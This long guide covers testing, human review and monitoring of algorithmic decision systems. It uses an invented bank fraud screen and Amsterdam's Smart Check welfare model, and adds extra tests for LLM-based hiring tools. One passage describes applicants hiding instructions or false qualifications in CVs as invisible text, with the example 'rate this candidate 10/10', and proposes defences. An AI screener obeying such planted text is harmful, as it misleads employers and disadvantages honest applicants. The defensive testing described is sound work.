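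Inaccurate base rates and small samples can spoil the comparison. The base rates may be wrong if the company has investigated group A more closely, because it will have found more fraud there. If a test includes 200 honest customers from one group and the true rate of wrong flags is 5%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 2,000 customers, the range is about 4% to 6%.

### Shadow runs

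Past cases may not resemble current ones, so the last test, called a shadow run, uses live cases. The system scores them while staff decide as before, without seeing the scores. Investigators later establish the facts and compare the scores with them.

The company might run the fraud screen for a month, then give investigators 200 flagged accounts mixed with unflagged ones, without telling them which are which. Frauds the screen missed are hard to find this way, because only 100 of the 94,150 unflagged accounts are fraudulent and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. To find more, the company can take more of the sample from accounts just below the flagging threshold, and wait a few months to see which accounts victims report.

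A shadow run can't show how people will react to the system. Reviewers may defer to a score once they see it, and fraudsters may change their methods. A small pilot with real consequences can test for these reactions, but the people in it can be harmed. Amsterdam used both a shadow run and a pilot.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application for irregularities and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. It was supposed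 to send fewer people to the investigators and find a higher share of applications with errors.

The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and sent everyone with a score above 0.56 for investigation. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to the inputs, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes.

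The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, objected. The city dropped some variables in response, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked it to abandon the experiment. The council argued that running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

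The city then used the first model to score applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much the choice of measure matters.

| First Smart Check model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
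| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

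The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards, the share of wrong flags was almost the same for both groups, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

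The correction also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. A better model can improve several measures at once, so Lighthouse goes a little too far in considering such trade-offs mathematically inevitable. But no model can match groups with different base rates on all of these measures unless it makes no mistakes.

In 2023, the city piloted the corrected Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. Flagged applicants now faced real investigations. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications with errors. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than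 others.

Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so a score of 0.56 meant something different in the pilot. A higher threshold could have prevented the excess flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. If, for illustration, the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a difference that large would arise about one time in six even if the model had the same underlying error rate for both.

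Outsiders also depended on the city for these figures, because privacy law kept it from sharing individual records. The city ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned the totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

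Those involved still disagree about the lesson. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the idea was wrong from the start, because nobody can predict individual behaviour well enough to judge citizens on the predictions. He had warned that correcting for nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that stopping was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers it had found to be biased. The consultant Jiahao Chen asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people.

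Groot Wassink's decision was sound regardless of who is right about fairness. Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, so it had no benefit to weigh against its risks. But Berkers has a point about the caseworkers. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Smart Check is one city's experience, and *Applied and Filtered* notes that independent evaluations of deployed public systems are rare. But Smart Check shows why the order of the tests matters, since the Participation Council had raised the question of purpose more than a year before the pilot.

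### Extra tests for language models

Unlike a conventional scorecard, a language model that screens job applications may give different answers to the same data, and it may use information its designers didn't select. Developers usually build such a tool on another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn that these developers may lack the technical information they need to prove compliance with the AI Act. They worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers. An employer who can't get answers from the supplier has to test the system to find them.

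An AI system can score the same CV differently each time it runs. Suppose an employer invites to interview everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. A tester submits one CV 20 times and gets scores from 66 to 74, eleven of them 70 or higher, so whether this applicant gets an interview depends on chance. The tester should repeat this with a few hundred CVs and report how many applicants would get a different outcome on another run. The employer can then average the scores from several runs, or have a recruiter read every CV near the threshold.

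**Reworded inputs.** A CV's score should barely change if the tester reorders its sections, uses synonyms or saves the file in another format. Punzi and colleagues note that extracting facts from CVs is difficult because layouts and wording vary, so an applicant with an unusual layout may lose points through an extraction error. The tester should also delete a qualification that the job requires. If the score doesn't fall, it isn't measuring that qualification.

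A tester can change only the name on a CV and compare the results. Researchers tested human employers this way long before language models existed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts a well-known field experiment in which identical CVs received 50% more callbacks with White-sounding names than with African American names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the method to language models. The researchers took 6,006 real job postings and made up four pairs of applicants for each. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers drew the applicants' schools and former employers from the posting's area and industry. This gave the models 48,048 applications to score, in 24,024 pairs.

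The test needs many pairs because the effects can be small. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 pairs, and the model favors the White applicant in 40, the Black applicant in 20, and treats the rest alike. That imbalance is unlikely to be chance. With 100 pairs, the same rates would give 4 against 2, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

Average scores can also miss the problem. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports an experiment with synthetic CVs in which language models wrote summaries for later stages of hiring. When the name on a CV changed, the summary framed the applicant in a subtly different way, which made later hiring judgements less stable. The effects were rare but consequential, and a smaller experiment might have missed them. An employer whose recruiters read summaries should therefore test the summaries as well as the scores, and count how many applicants cross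 the threshold when only the name changes.

Applicants can hide instructions in a CV as text that recruiters don't see but the model reads, such as white letters on a white background. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study that found such text in around 1% of about 200,000 real CVs, a share that had risen over the previous one to two years. At that rate, an employer with 400 applicants would receive about four such CVs.

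*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that applicants who put hidden text in their resumes overwhelmingly prefer to add false qualifications, such as years of experience with a programming language, rather than an obvious command such as "rate this candidate 10/10". A filter that looks only for commands would miss most of these. A better defence is to compare the text the model receives with the text visible on the page.

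*ResumeShield* has a test set covering nine ways of hiding text, and counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome. An employer can do the same on a small scale by hiding text in 50 rejected CVs and counting how many then pass the screening. Testers should also include CVs from honest applicants, because a template can contain hidden text that the applicant doesn't know about.

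### Writing the impact assessment

An impact assessment is a written study, done before a system is used, of whom the system may harm, how, and what will prevent that harm. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires one from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027, as do the Act's other duties for listed uses. A private employer that uses AI to rank CVs doesn't need an assessment under Article 27, though it will often need a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR.

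The invented fraud screen probably falls outside Article 27 too, but the company can still use the article's six headings.

| What Article 27 asks for | Invented entry for the fraud screen |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | Choosing accounts for a fraud inquiry |
| How long and how often | Daily for 12 months, then a new approval |
| Who is likely to be affected | All account holders, above all those with no other account |
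| The specific risks of harm | 4,950 needless inquiries a month, and lost wages if reviewers wrongly suspend |
| How people will oversee it | A reviewer needs evidence beyond the score to suspend an account |
| What happens if harm occurs | The head of complaints can pause the screen, and customers can complain by phone |

The deployer must send the results to the supervisory authority and update the assessment when the facts change. The assessment's six headings don't expressly require error rates or consideration of whether the decision should be automated at all. Article 35 of the GDPR fills part of this gap by requiring an assessment of whether the use of personal data is necessary and proportionate.

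Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that sorts federal systems into four impact levels. The risk questions cover the reasons for automating, the people affected, the kind of decision, how reversible its effects are, and the data. The safeguard questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness. The department adds up the points and publishes the result.

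If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A system with 58% of the maximum risk score would then drop from level III to level II, where it may decide without a person. This rewards departments for adopting safeguards, but also gives them a reason to report safeguards they haven't put into practice.

An assessment becomes a formality when nothing in it can change the decision to use the system. This happens easily if the organisation has already bought the system, if the team that wants it writes the assessment, or if the text describes risks without figures. Amsterdam did better with Smart Check, because it measured the model and stopped the project. But the city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work.

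The public record also stayed wrong. The Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide for Smart Check, and marks it as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot's results had contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second almost two years before that change.

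An assessment is more useful if it names in advance the results that would end the project. For the fraud screen, the owner might write that it will not go live if fewer than 12% of its flags in the shadow run are correct, or if honest customers in any large group are flagged at more than 1.5 times the rate for all honest customers. Someone outside her department should check the results against these limits and sign the assessment. If the owner wants to change a limit after seeing the results, she should have to explain why to the board's risk committee.

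## Designing human review that catches errors

The impact assessment for the hypothetical fraud screen relies on reviewers, who must have evidence beyond the score before they suspend an account. The screen flags 4,950 honest customers each month, and this requirement protects them only if reviewers can tell wrong flags from right ones. In most experiments, people have done this badly.

### Experiments on reviewers

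Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept a wrong output, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject a right one. The same person can make both errors on different cases, so telling reviewers to trust the system more, or less, won't make them better at spotting its mistakes.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, describes an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich. In autumn 2021 the students predicted from short profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or an almost identical one from another person. Among students who had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the model. Letting students adjust the estimate raised this preference by 7 percentage points and made them more confident, but their adjustments lowered accuracy. They were also less likely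 to adjust the estimates with the largest errors. The students probably had little information they could use to correct the model, since they saw only a short profile.

For the European Commission Joint Research Centre's study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants had already done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The staff earned more by choosing applicants who had done well at the sums or repaid more. Of the staff, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans.

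The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed it just as readily as the second group followed the fair AI. Participants who decided alone had favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality, partly because participants overrode it in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred.

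Neither AI had much influence on any single choice. Even when an AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion. But this weak influence should not reassure deployers, because the advice still reversed the direction of the gender bias.

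*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most encouraging experiment, which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answers. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. About half of this advice was right, so these rates understate how often people followed wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

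Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish this. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds against the public's 52%, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way.

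Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates how stubborn people were. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 trials with advice, and the researchers count 516. So they seem to have included trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

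Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews this literature, including his own experiments with Chen on risk scores. The scores could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were usually wrong when they departed from a score, and they used the scores in racially biased ways. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, a score also led people to give risk more weight than other considerations. A score may therefore affect what a reviewer focuses on even when she disagrees with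 it.

### Reviewers at work

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In such an office, a low override rate would not show whether the categories were right.

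Bulk approval leaves even less room for judgement. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total, compared with 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each. Cigna disputed the reporting.

Reviewers who do use their discretion may use it badly. Green notes that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. In London, police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

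But review has sometimes worked. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff deciding which reports of neglect and abuse to investigate overrode many of the algorithm's errors, probably because they knew what the caller had alleged and could compare it with the score. The ETH students had no comparable information. Independent evidence isn't always enough, since the radiologists had the mammograms, but without it a reviewer can do little more than guess when the model is wrong.

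### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to test before launch whether people can oversee the system effectively.

Green argues that these policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make it acceptable to use systems that nobody would otherwise trust. They also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible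 than the detective.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the system was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it wanted people to review the output, it would have to show in experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, that people could do this and that decisions improved. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires departments to get the city council's consent for surveillance technology.

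One reply is that the experiments have mostly tested poorly designed review, and that better designs might catch more errors. Green accepts that this is an open question, but doubts that design can solve the whole problem. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. He adds that even perfect reviewers couldn't justify a system whose purpose is unjust.

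The legal scholar Johann Laux also distrusts reviewers but would keep them. In his proposal, which EDPS summarises, organisations would assume that overseers will be biased or mistaken and guard against this by rotating them, having several people decide together, publishing tests of how well the oversight works and letting affected people go to court. This is compatible with most of what Green wants, since both would make the organisation prove that its review works.

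The harder disagreement is over what would have happened without the reviewers. Suppose reviewers of the invented fraud screen release only 20% of the honest customers it flags. If the company would have launched the screen anyway, the reviewers save 990 people a month from losing their accounts. But if it launched the screen only because somebody promised human review, 3,960 honest customers a month lose their accounts as a result of that promise. Green's concern is strongest in the second case, so a company should decide whether the screen is good enough before discussing who will review its results.

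A private company has no electorate to approve its plans, but it can run the same test. It could give reviewers 300 past flags with known outcomes, showing the score for half of them, and compare the reviewers' accuracy with the screen's. If the reviewers do no better than the screen alone, the company has no reason to think that review will protect its customers.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

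Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly places duties on providers, who must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

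The test under the UK's Articles 22A to 22D is whether a human was meaningfully involved in taking the decision. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. California's test of knowledge, analysis and authority is more specific.

A reviewer who misses most errors can satisfy the European, British and Californian rules. Green found similar conditions in policies that demand meaningful oversight, and argues that these conditions either don't improve decisions or are very hard to meet. For example, judges already have authority to override algorithmic recommendations, and often use it badly. The legal tests still help exclude the worst arrangements, such as a clerk who approves a list of names without opening the files.

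A deployer that wants to show its reviewers are meaningfully involved should keep evidence of what they did. For the invented fraud screen, this could be how long each file was open, which records the reviewer looked at, what she concluded and why, and whether the screen had already suspended the account.

### The cost of reviewing every flag

The earlier estimate of ten minutes per flag leaves a reviewer little time to form her own view, check the evidence and write down a reason. At 15 minutes each, 5,850 flags take 1,463 hours a month. If a full-time reviewer can spend 120 hours a month on cases, after training, breaks and leave, the company needs about 12 reviewers.

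| Invented month, all 5,850 flags reviewed | Reviewers release 80% of honest customers | Reviewers release 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers released | 3,960 | 990 |
| Honest customers who stay suspended | 990 | 3,960 |
| Fraudsters who stay suspended, if reviewers miss none | 900 | 900 |
| Honest share of those suspended | 52% | 81% |
| Hours of review | 1,463 | 1,463 |

Bad review costs as much as good review, so the company can't tell from its monthly staffing bill which kind it has bought. Even the better reviewers leave more honest customers than fraudsters suspended. To meet the earlier standard that at least 80% of suspended accounts should be fraudulent, they could leave no more than 225 honest customers suspended, which would require recognising more than 95% of the wrong flags.

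In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. The checklist warns that a system is deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and shouldn't go into production until the risks are under control. In the better column of the table, reviewers reverse 3,960 of 5,850 flags (68%), so the invented screen is unfit to suspend accounts by this standard.

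The screen may still be suitable for choosing which accounts a person reviews, if those accounts stay open during the review. The company should therefore change what the screen is allowed to do before hiring 12 people to undo its decisions.

### Choosing which cases go to a person

In the invented test results, reviewers' time is better spent on accounts scoring from 0.97 to 0.99 than on those scoring from 0.90 to 0.97. The lower band produces 4,500 flags, of which 300 are frauds, and takes 1,125 hours to review, or 3.75 hours for each fraud. The higher band has 1,000 accounts, of which 280 are frauds, and takes 250 hours, or about 54 minutes for each fraud.

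If a missed fraud costs €100, as in the earlier example, reviewing an account in the lower band prevents an average loss of €6.67. A 15-minute review is worthwhile only if a reviewer costs less than about €27 an hour. The company could instead leave these accounts open and hold only unusually large payments. Reviewing every account above 0.97 before suspending it, including the 350 with the highest scores, would then take about 338 hours a month, or three reviewers. The company would miss up to 300 frauds, or €30,000 in losses, but would stop treating 4,200 honest customers as suspects.

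The choice of cases for human review shouldn't depend on scores alone. An account that receives someone's wages should be reviewed even if its score is extreme, because a mistake would do more harm, and so should a case with contradictory records. The EDPS recommends that systems hand such cases to a person, but warns that systems often fail to detect the cases they can't handle. Reviewers should therefore also get a random selection of cases that the system classifies as easy.

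### Judging the case before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 first will tend to look for reasons to confirm it. To prevent this, the software can hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional answer and a reason for it. She can then change her answer, but the system keeps both.

Green cites experiments in which a preliminary judgement of this kind improved the combined decisions of people and algorithms. It doesn't always stop people from following bad advice, since everyone in the aircraft experiment answered before getting advice and some still abandoned correct answers. But recording both answers lets the company count how often the score turned a right judgement into a wrong one, and how often it turned a wrong one into a right one.

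Hiding the score achieves little if the queue contains only flagged accounts, because the reviewer knows the screen flagged each one before she opens the file. The company can mix in unflagged accounts without marking them, say one for every four flagged ones. For the 1,350 flags above 0.97, this adds about 338 accounts and 84 hours of review a month. It also gives the company a small check on what the screen misses.

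Some decisions are too urgent for two steps. If a large payment is about to leave an account, the system can hold the payment while the reviewer works. A hold is easier to undo than a suspension of the whole account.

### Evidence the reviewer can check

The reviewer needs the facts behind the flag and, if possible, facts that the model didn't use. In the fraud example, these might be the customer's travel booking, a call to the number on file or the sender's explanation of a large payment. If the file holds only the score and the inputs that produced it, she is in much the same position as the ETH students.

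Explanations of the score are less helpful than they seem. In a 2021 experiment described by EDPS, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Other research that EDPS cites suggests that explanations can reduce overreliance if the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. A company can't assume either effect, so it should test the explanation with its own reviewers, using cases where the model is wrong.

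The EDPS checklist also calls for a confidence score next to each output. For the invented screen, "About 7 in 100 accounts with this score were frauds" would be much harder to misread than "0.93".

The screen should hide information the reviewer doesn't need. EDPS recommends masking sensitive data to protect privacy. The experiment with bankers and recruiters also supports masking, because participants' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their decisions. If a customer's name and nationality have no bearing on whether a payment was fraudulent, the reviewer doesn't need to see them.

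### Time, authority and blame

At 15 minutes a case, a reviewer can handle 24 cases in six hours. This should be a maximum, and if more cases need review, the manager should have to reduce the number of flags or hire another reviewer. The EDPS checklist recommends a fixed limit for each shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. A daily minimum would weaken review, because reviewers can always meet it by reading less.

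Job descriptions should state that reviewers have the authority to override the system and give examples of when to use it. Bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre study asked for this guidance. They also said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. An employer that wants them to protect applicants or customers therefore has to say so, and must not set targets that conflict with that instruction. Tying staff performance to an algorithm's estimate, as naviHealth did, creates such a conflict.

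Reviewers already have a personal reason to confirm flags, because a mistaken release is attributed to them. Managers should therefore examine wrong suspensions as often as mistaken releases. After either mistake, managers should first ask what the reviewer could see, how long she had and whether others made the same mistake. The checklist calls for this kind of inquiry into causes, and for letting reviewers halt the whole system without penalty if they suspect a general fault.

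Reviewers' training should include real failures of the system. Practice with them can reduce automation bias, according to the EDPS, though Green points out that training doesn't eliminate it. Reviewers also need to decide some cases without the system, or they may lose the skill they are supposed to contribute.

### When to add a second reviewer

The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently review decisions that seriously affect people. For the invented screen, the second person can review only the accounts that the first reviewer wants to suspend.

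Suppose each reviewer releases 80% of honest customers and 10% of fraudsters. If the company reviews all 5,850 flags once, 990 honest customers and 810 fraudsters remain flagged. A second review of these 1,800 cases takes 450 hours and leaves 198 honest customers and 729 fraudsters. Almost 79% of suspensions would then be correct, compared with 45% after one review, though 81 more fraudsters would keep their accounts.

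This calculation assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's. If she can see her colleague's answer, she may simply agree, and if both see the same misleading score, they may make the same mistake. Each should therefore work without knowing what the other decided. When they disagree, somebody has to break the tie, and for a suspension it is reasonable to leave the account open until a senior reviewer decides.

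When there are two reviewers, each can also more easily rely on the other to catch errors. The company can detect this by comparing how often the reviewers agree on ordinary cases with how often they are right on cases whose answers it already knows.

### Seeded cases and override rates

Managers often judge review by the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. According to EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Managers can't tell from the override rate whether police showed automation bias or the system was usually right.

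Reviewers in the invented board report reversed 1,755 of 5,850 suspensions, or 30%. Those customers might all have been honest, but releasing 30% of accounts at random would produce the same total, with 1,485 honest customers and 270 fraudsters.

Targets for the override rate make this worse. European and British guidance cited by Green warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often, while the EDPS regards frequent intervention as a sign of a bad system. A company could conclude that it needs a respectable rate somewhere in between, and its reviewers would produce one. The right override rate depends on how often the system is wrong. It would be about 2% for a system that errs in 2% of cases, and about 85% for the invented screen's flags.

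The company can check whether reviewers catch errors by mixing unmarked cases with known right answers, called seeded cases, into the real ones. Airports do this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. The EDPS checklist recommends testing reviewers in a similar way and recording their accuracy and speed, provided the tests harm nobody.

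The fraud team could take old cases that investigators have resolved, change the names and dates, and give each reviewer 20 a month. Ten should be honest customers with high scores and ten should be real frauds, because if all 20 were honest, a reviewer who released everyone would get a perfect result. For 12 reviewers, this is 240 cases and 60 hours a month, about 4% of the time needed to review all the flags. The software must keep these cases separate from real accounts.

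If the team recognises 80% of 120 honest cases in a month, its true rate is probably between 73% and 87%. Ten cases are far too few to judge one reviewer, because someone who recognises 80% of honest customers on average will recognise six or fewer out of ten about one month in eight. The company should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions about a reviewer, and use the individual results for feedback in the meantime.

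Seeded cases can become less useful if they always contain the same mistake or look older than the others. They also can't include faults that nobody has discovered yet, so the team should study real overrides too and sort them by reason. If reviewers keep releasing customers who have just moved abroad, the screen is at fault and needs correcting. If one reviewer releases far fewer people from a particular group than her colleagues do in similar cases, the fault may be hers.

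### Fluent text and high-volume agents

A language model can write a persuasive case for any suspension, such as "The customer logged in from a new country, received €2,900 within an hour and tried to withdraw it." Reviewers may judge whether the account sounds plausible instead of checking whether it happened. Green cites an experiment in which explanations increased people's trust even when the explanations weren't based on how the algorithm worked.

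An AI system that performs well on other tasks can still get a text wrong. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the same system can solve difficult problems and fail at simpler ones. A reviewer who has read 50 accurate summaries has little reason to expect the next one to confuse two customers.

The software should therefore link each factual claim to the record it came from, and the reviewer should open the records the decision depends on before reading the summary. The company can test whether this works by planting cases in which a well-written summary gets one important fact wrong. If reviewers miss most of these errors, the company should remove the summary and show only the records.

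AI agents carry out a series of steps with little supervision, which gives reviewers more to check. If the invented company replaced its screen's simple flags with an agent that took 12 steps, such as searching records, writing to the customer and freezing a card, on each of 5,850 cases a month, spending one minute on each of the 70,200 steps would take 1,170 hours. Reviewers could also miss errors this way, because a step can look reasonable by itself but rest on an earlier mistake. A person should instead review the whole history of the case before approving any step that is hard to undo, such as freezing a card or closing an account.

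For the remaining steps, people may have to read logs afterwards. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this for three months, checking at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and sharing cases with colleagues made it less lonely, but they still doubted whether it mattered.

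The study involved eight tutors and a low-stakes task, so it can't show how fraud reviewers would react. It suggests a limit to what better software can do, because the tutors' comments changed the assistant only once during the study. If a reviewer reports that the invented agent keeps mistaking students' rent payments for fraud, someone should tell her within days whether the company has confirmed the fault and what it has changed.

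## Monitoring decisions after launch

Reviewers report only the faults they notice. To find the others, the company in the invented example has to log every decision and check a random sample. It also needs alarms for sudden changes, because customers, fraudsters and the supplier's model change after the tests.

### What to log for each decision

A log should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened to a particular person and why. This invented record is about a customer whom the fraud screen flagged and a reviewer released.

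| Field | Invented record |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Account 20417, 3 March, 03:12 |
| Inputs | Login from Lisbon, new phone, €2,900 received 41 minutes earlier |
| Model version | Supplier's version 4.2.1 |
| Prompt version | Case-summary prompt, version 17 |
| Score and threshold | 0.93, with flags at 0.90 or above |
| What the system did | Flagged the account and sent it to a reviewer |
| Reviewer's action | Released the account after 14 minutes |
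| Reviewer's reason | Employer confirmed a bonus, and customer confirmed the trip |
| Outcome for the customer | Account stayed open |
| Later finding | Honest, according to an investigator on 9 April |

The log has to hold the inputs as the model received them. A link to the customer database isn't enough, because the customer's phone and address may have changed by the time she complains. Each record also has to include the threshold used for that decision, because a manager may change it later.

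A prompt is the written instruction that a language model gets with each case, here to summarise the file for the reviewer. Small changes to it can alter the results. *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (2026) describes a language-model system that looks for rules in physiological data. The failures the system's developers saw included sensitivity to the prompt, drifting thresholds and differences between model versions. They record a hash of the files behind each run, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character.

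The company should also log the 94,150 accounts a month that the screen doesn't flag. Otherwise nobody can check them later. Storage is rarely a good reason not to, since 100,000 records of 5 kilobytes each take up about 500 megabytes.

Someone can test the log each month by taking 20 old records, running the stored inputs through the stored version of the model and comparing the new scores with the recorded ones. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so its log has to include the full text of the original answer.

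### Why the sample must be random

Checking only disputed cases misses the errors that nobody disputes. Teams may do it anyway because somebody already has to open the disputed files. In the earlier invented example, the screen wrongly flagged 4,950 honest customers, and 60% of them never complained. A team that looked only at complaints would see only 1,980 of those errors.

Checking every flag would reveal all 4,950 false alarms but none of the 100 frauds the screen missed. If the screen began missing 200 frauds a month, its precision would fall only from 15.4% to 13.9%. A team that checked a few hundred flags could easily mistake that drop for chance variation.

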